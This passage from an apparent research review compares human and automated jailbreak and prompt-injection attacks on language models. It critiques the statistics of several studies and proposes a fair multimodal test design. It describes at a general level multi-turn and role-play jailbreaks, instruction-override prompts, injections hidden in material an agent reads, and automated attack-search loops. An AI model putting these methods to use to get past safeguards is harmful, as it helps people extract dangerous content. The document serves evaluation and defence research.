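The appendix's figures for GPT-4o are correct, or very nearly. Ford and colleagues report that from GPT-4o to GPT-5 the rate rose by 18 points for images and fell by 4 for text, which fits the appendix but not the main text. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025), an earlier paper on the first phase, also gives the number of ratings at each level of harm. Those counts give GPT-4o rates of 8% and 30%. For some other models they give slightly different rates from the appendix, such as 11% overall for Claude Sonnet 3.5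 instead of 9%. The table therefore uses the counts for the four older models.

| Model | Image and text | Text only | Moderately harmful or worse, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 53.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 30.9% |
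| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | 26.9% |

Text prompts did better on three of the four older models. Among the newer models, only Pixtral Large shows much difference.

In the earlier paper, Ford and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but the published rates match the share of *ratings* above "not at all harmful". If 3 of an answer's 12 raters call it mildly harmful, the answer counts as a quarter of a success. A rate of 27% could therefore mean that about a quarter of the prompts clearly worked, or that a few raters objected to nearly every answer. The second probably explains part of GPT-5's rate, because raters agreed exactly on the score for its answers only 62% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-4o.

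The low threshold also affects the paper's main conclusion that safety can get worse from one generation to the next. GPT's overall rate rose from 19% to 27%, but most of the new ratings were "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as a negligible impact. GPT's rate for "moderately harmful" or worse fell from 15.2% to 12.7%. Claude's rate rose by both measures.

GPT-5's mild ratings may come from a change in how it refuses requests. Stock refusals made up 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5. With GPT-5, OpenAI had begun to reward safe partial answers, which give raters more to object to than one-line refusals do. Each phase also had a different panel of raters, which could explain some of the difference.

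The newer models had an advantage because nobody revised the prompts for them. When an older model refused, the red teamers could revise the prompt and try again. People who could adapt their prompts to GPT-5 would probably do better than 27%.

Role-play was the most effective of the named strategies, with an estimated success rate of 32%, and telling the model to ignore its instructions was the least effective, at 7%. The statistical model behind these estimates did not fully converge, but the ranking is consistent with the 2026 audio comparison, in which narrative framing did much better than literal jailbreaks.

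These results don't show whether people write better attacks than software, because the study used no prompts written by software. IDEATOR's results on GPT-5 don't answer the question either, because IDEATOR had several tries per request and a model judged the answers. The studies below compare people and software directly, but only on text.

### Crucible: users with programs solved more

Crucible is a public website, run by the security company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. In many of its puzzles, the player tries to make a protected model reveal a secret string, so these are not jailbreaks in the narrow sense of getting forbidden content. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. They report a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

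In these percentages, all of one user's attempts at one puzzle count as a single case. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The paper also describes 5.2% sometimes as the share of users who used automation and sometimes as the share of attacks that did. The figure fits combinations of user and puzzle best, since 347 of the 6,627 involved automation.

In 187 of the 347 cases labeled "automated", the user worked partly by hand, and a puzzle counted as an automated success even if a hand-written prompt had solved it. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. People also decided what their programs should try, which made many of the attacks semi-automated.

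Differences in puzzle difficulty don't explain the gap between manual users and those who used programs. At their published success rate on each puzzle, manual users would have solved roughly 48% if they had attempted the same mix of puzzles as the automating users, which is almost exactly the share they did solve.

The higher success rate of automated attacks might be due to who uses them. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than someone who leaves after typing three prompts, which counts as a manual failure. Mulla and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction. People rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so most quick solves are counted as manual. The median successful solve took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation.

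The team classified sessions partly by their number of attempts, first labelling those with 10 or fewer as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Language models helped to classify the less obvious sessions, but their labels often differed. Claude 3.7 classified 580 sessions as automated and GPT-4o classified 881.

Automated sessions certainly involved more attempts, but the paper's averages of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual session can't both be right. Across 868 automated sessions, an average of 472.5 would mean about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the whole dataset. If the manual average is correct, the automated average can be at most about 72. That is still nine times as many attempts, which may account for most of the automated sessions' advantage. The data don't show how the manual users would have done if they had kept going for as long.

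### HarmBench: people broke more defences

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. Experienced red teamers attacked four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. Up to three people worked separately on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. The researchers compared their results with those of six existing attack programs.

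| Defence | People | Best single program | Six programs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, people achieved success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single digits. This is true of CYGNET, and of LAT if each automated attack is considered separately. But people reached only 51.7% against RR, and automated attacks had success rates far above single digits against DERTA. The 0% rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different set-up.

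People still outperformed the automated attacks by a wide margin, even though their attacks were judged more strictly. A successful human attack needed approval from the person who wrote it, a second person and GPT-4o, while an automated attack needed approval from only one person and GPT-4o. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the human attacks that reviewers had already accepted.

The results also suggest that automated attacks are a poor way to predict which defence will better resist human attackers. Automated attacks had never broken CYGNET and had occasionally broken RR, but the red teamers broke CYGNET more often than RR.

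### Why the two results can both hold

The clearest difference is that the red teamers could hold a conversation with the model, while each program had to fit its attack into one message. Of the successful human attacks, 91.6% took more than one turn. People therefore succeeded in a single turn on only about 6% of all requests, close to what the best programs managed against RR and LAT. This isn't a fair estimate of what people can do in one message, because nobody asked them to try. It does show that most of their advantage over the programs came in attacks that took more than one turn.

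More recent tests confirm that the number of turns can matter greatly. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. The success rate was 2.7% with one turn and 24.7% with several on GPT-5.4, and 18.1% and 73.4% on Gemini 3 Pro. But on Amazon's Nova Lite, the multi-turn rate was 35 percentage points lower than the single-turn rate. The single-turn and multi-turn tests used different prompts, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to the number of turns.

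The tasks also differed. A program attacking Crucible can often detect success because the secret string appears in the answer, so it can try hundreds of variations and stop when one works. Harmful content has no such marker, so a program has to rely on another model's score, and may find ways to raise that score without eliciting anything harmful. In a later study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, one attack program got high scores by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it.

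Li and colleagues also ran six existing programs at their default settings, without adapting them to the defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack one defence at a time, rewarding it for progress. Against circuit breakers, the technique behind RR, it succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. It had access to the probabilities that the target gave to each word, which the human red teamers in 2024 did not. Still, the 8.3% in the table evidently reflects those six programs more than the limits of automation.

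Li and colleagues paid for a lot of skilled labour. They estimate that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than running automated attacks, and warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison. On Crucible, by contrast, most people worked for fun or practice and could stop whenever they liked. A typical user made 18 attempts.

### A crowd of people against one search

Nasr and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Here the attacker wants the agent to do something its user never asked for, such as sending an email or deleting a file. More than 500 people attacked scenarios in an online competition, and an automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios, which paired several defences with several models.

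The search worked much like IDEATOR's loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a sample of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new ones, and another model rated each result from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, so people had a collective success rate of 100%, compared with 69% for the search. But this compares one run of the search with many people, who together had many tries. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time.

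A second run of the search might also have helped. Two runs would reach about 90% if the search's failures were pure luck, but a second run would add nothing if the nine remaining scenarios were beyond it. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several short runs might have been a better use of the 800 queries than one long one.

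Individual people did about as well as the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse. A difference of two scenarios out of 29 could easily be due to chance. The participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

The competition shows how much a fixed set of prompts can miss. Against GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, a standard injection text never worked, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. Ford and colleagues also reused a fixed set of prompts on newer models, though their prompts were far more varied than a single template.

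The search dates from 2025, and the models that could run it have improved a great deal since. A search built today would probably exceed 69%, provided that the newer model doesn't refuse to write the attacks.

### People helped by an AI assistant

People can also use a model to help them write prompts, which makes the attack semi-automated. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, tested this with 92 participants. Half rated themselves as fairly knowledgeable about jailbreaks and half did not. Within each half, the team let 23 people use ChatGPT as an assistant and told the other 23 to work alone. Everyone had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible.

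The assistant made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.1159). This is weak evidence that assistants don't help. With 46 people on each side, a test at the usual 5% level would detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations four times out of five and often miss a smaller one. The task was also quite easy, and many people who worked alone got detailed stories, leaving little room for improvement. (The reported test statistic would normally give a p-value of about 0.15, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong, but neither would be significant.)

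How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. Others got further by asking it to write a small part of the prompt, such as an excuse or a scenario, or to reword a draft. One participant passed messages back and forth between the assistant and the target so that the assistant could adjust to each refusal, a loop that IDEATOR runs without a person.

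Yu and colleagues then automated such a loop, using one model to rewrite the prompt and another to rate the harm in the target's answer. They ran it on 766 prompts that people had tried without success in the experiment, and it turned 729 of them (95%) into successes. But all the prompts were for the same fake-news task, the loop could keep trying, and the target model is now obsolete.

The team also chose the three kinds of change the software makes, based on what had worked in human prompts. Mulla and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people find a promising approach and programs work through its variations. Their own data don't clearly support this, since the mixed cases on Crucible did worse than the purely automated ones. That could be because people turned to a program when they were already stuck on a puzzle.

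### How long a jailbreak takes

Success rates depend on how long attackers keep going, so the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the safeguards of leading models, also measures the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. This is a method that reliably gets harmful information over many requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the institute took about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

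Part of that increase comes from how the time was measured. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it, whereas the seven hours presumably include some time spent on invention. Davies calls time a rough metric. Despite the increase, his team had broken every model it had tested.

The time needed also depends on the subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies credits targeted work by the companies, such as classifiers for particular dangers, and sees little sign that models resist jailbreaks better simply because they are more capable.

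Davies does not separate the hours people spent from the work software did, so these figures can't show which is better, but they do show how misleading a fixed time limit can be. With a 30-minute cap, like the one each red teamer had in the HarmBench study, an attacker might break the first model almost every time and the second almost never, while with a ten-hour cap the two models could look equally weak.

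### A fair test for multimodal models

A fair comparison would have people and software attack the same multimodal model, with the same requests and under the same limits.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target | One fixed version, with the same settings and filters for everyone |
| Requests | The same new set for everyone, with a separate set for practice |
| Attackers | People alone, people with an AI assistant, and software alone |
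| Baseline | The plain request, repeated as often as the attackers may try |
| Turns | One test with a single turn and another with up to ten |
| Budget | The same limits on queries and money, with results recorded along the way |
| Form | Each attack typed, spoken and, where possible, placed in an image |
| Judges | Two or more people who see only the original request and the answer |

The model's settings need as much care as the choice of model. Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. That effect could easily be larger than the difference in success rate between prompts written by people and automated attacks.

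No single limit on queries, time or money is fair to both people and software. People send few queries and take a long time over them, while software can send hundreds in the time a person needs to write one. The test should record each success as it happens and show how the success rate grows with queries, time and money. It would be useful to know if, for example, people lead for the first 50 queries but software leads after 500.

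Money is the easiest way to put both on one scale. If building an attack costs $F$ and it then runs on $n$ requests, each taking $t$ hours of work at an hourly wage $w$ and $q$ queries at a price of $c$, with a success rate of $s$, then

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{F/n+wt+cq}{s}$$

Suppose a person earns $40 an hour, spends half an hour and 15 one-cent queries on each request, and succeeds 60% of the time. Each success costs about $34. Now suppose a program costs $8,000 to build, sends 400 one-cent queries per request, and succeeds 40% of the time. Each of its successes costs $210 if it attempts 100 requests and $12 if it attempts 10,000. The program becomes cheaper per success than the person at around 850 requests, so a company checking every new release might well prefer it, even though the person succeeds on a larger share of requests.

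The software should get as many independent runs at each request as there are people attempting it, so three people should be compared with three runs. The results should give the average success rate per person and per run, as well as the share of requests on which at least one person succeeded and the share on which at least one run did. Organisers should assign people to requests at random, so that the most skilled don't all choose the same ones, and should not let participants decide when to use software.

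In speech tests, human and automated attackers should first use the same synthetic voice. Otherwise a person could win through expressive delivery rather than better wording. A separate round could let people use their own voices and let software choose a speaking style. Comparing each prompt with a typed counterpart, as in Ford and colleagues' study, would show whether speech or images added anything.

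The judges should not see the prompts, because their style could reveal whether a person or a program wrote them. An answer may still reveal this, for example by continuing a story, so the blinding won't be perfect. The judges should also record how specific and useful each answer is. The software will need a model to guide it, but that model's output should not count toward the final result.

**Size.** Testing both sides on the same requests makes the comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the share of requests that only people break and $c$ the share that only software breaks. The difference between the two success rates is $b-c$, and its 95% margin of error is about

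$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If people alone succeed on 25% of the requests and software alone succeeds on 10%, the difference is 15 points. With 29 requests, the number of scenarios in the prompt-injection study, the margin of error would be plus or minus 21 points, too wide to show which did better. With 200 requests, it would be 8 points. These margins don't include the uncertainty added by the skill of the particular people who took part.

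Each human group would need 300 hours if three people spent half an hour each on every one of the 200 requests. That is a lot of work but feasible. Li and colleagues spent 240 hours red teaming on a separate test with just 43 biology questions.
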